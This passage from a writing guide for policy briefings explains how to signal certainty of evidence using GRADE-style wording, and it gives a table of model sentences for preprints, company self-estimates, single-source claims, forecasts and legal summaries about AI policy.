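Busy readers may see only a briefing's sentence about a paper, so that sentence has to convey how certain the evidence is. Under the GRADE convention, a reviewer with high confidence in the evidence writes that a measure "reduces" a harm. With moderate confidence, the reviewer writes that it "probably reduces" the harm, with low confidence that it "may reduce" the harm, and with very low confidence that the evidence is "very uncertain". "Studies show" and "experts agree" are best avoided unless the writer has counted the independent studies or experts.

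It is rarely enough to add "not peer reviewed" in brackets, which tells a minister that something is missing but not whether it matters. The wordings below name the source's status and the weakness most likely to affect the decision:

| Situation | Model wording |
|---|---|
| A well-designed preprint | "In a randomised trial that no journal had reviewed when it appeared, 5.2% of beginners with language models completed the core laboratory tasks, against 6.6% of those without. The trial was too small to rule out a large effect either way, and it used models from 2025." |
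| A company's figure about itself | "Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research in August 2026. The company's own models made the ratings, and outsiders cannot check them." |
| Several reports with one origin | "Three reports make this claim, but all of them rely on the same one-hour classroom exercise from 2023, which had no control group." |
| A forecast without a record | "The institute puts the probability at 30% by the end of 2028. It has not published earlier forecasts that would show how accurate it is." |
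| A white paper's account of the law | "Article 51 of the AI Act allows regulators to consider benchmarks, but its only numerical threshold is training computation." (Cite the Act, not the white paper.) |
| An argument that stands on its own | "A Stanford policy brief argues that a multiple-choice science test cannot establish general reasoning ability. The argument does not depend on unpublished data." |
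| A proposal with evidence of the problem only | "The authors recommend licensing. They provide good evidence of the danger but none that licensing would reduce it, and they do not estimate the cost." |
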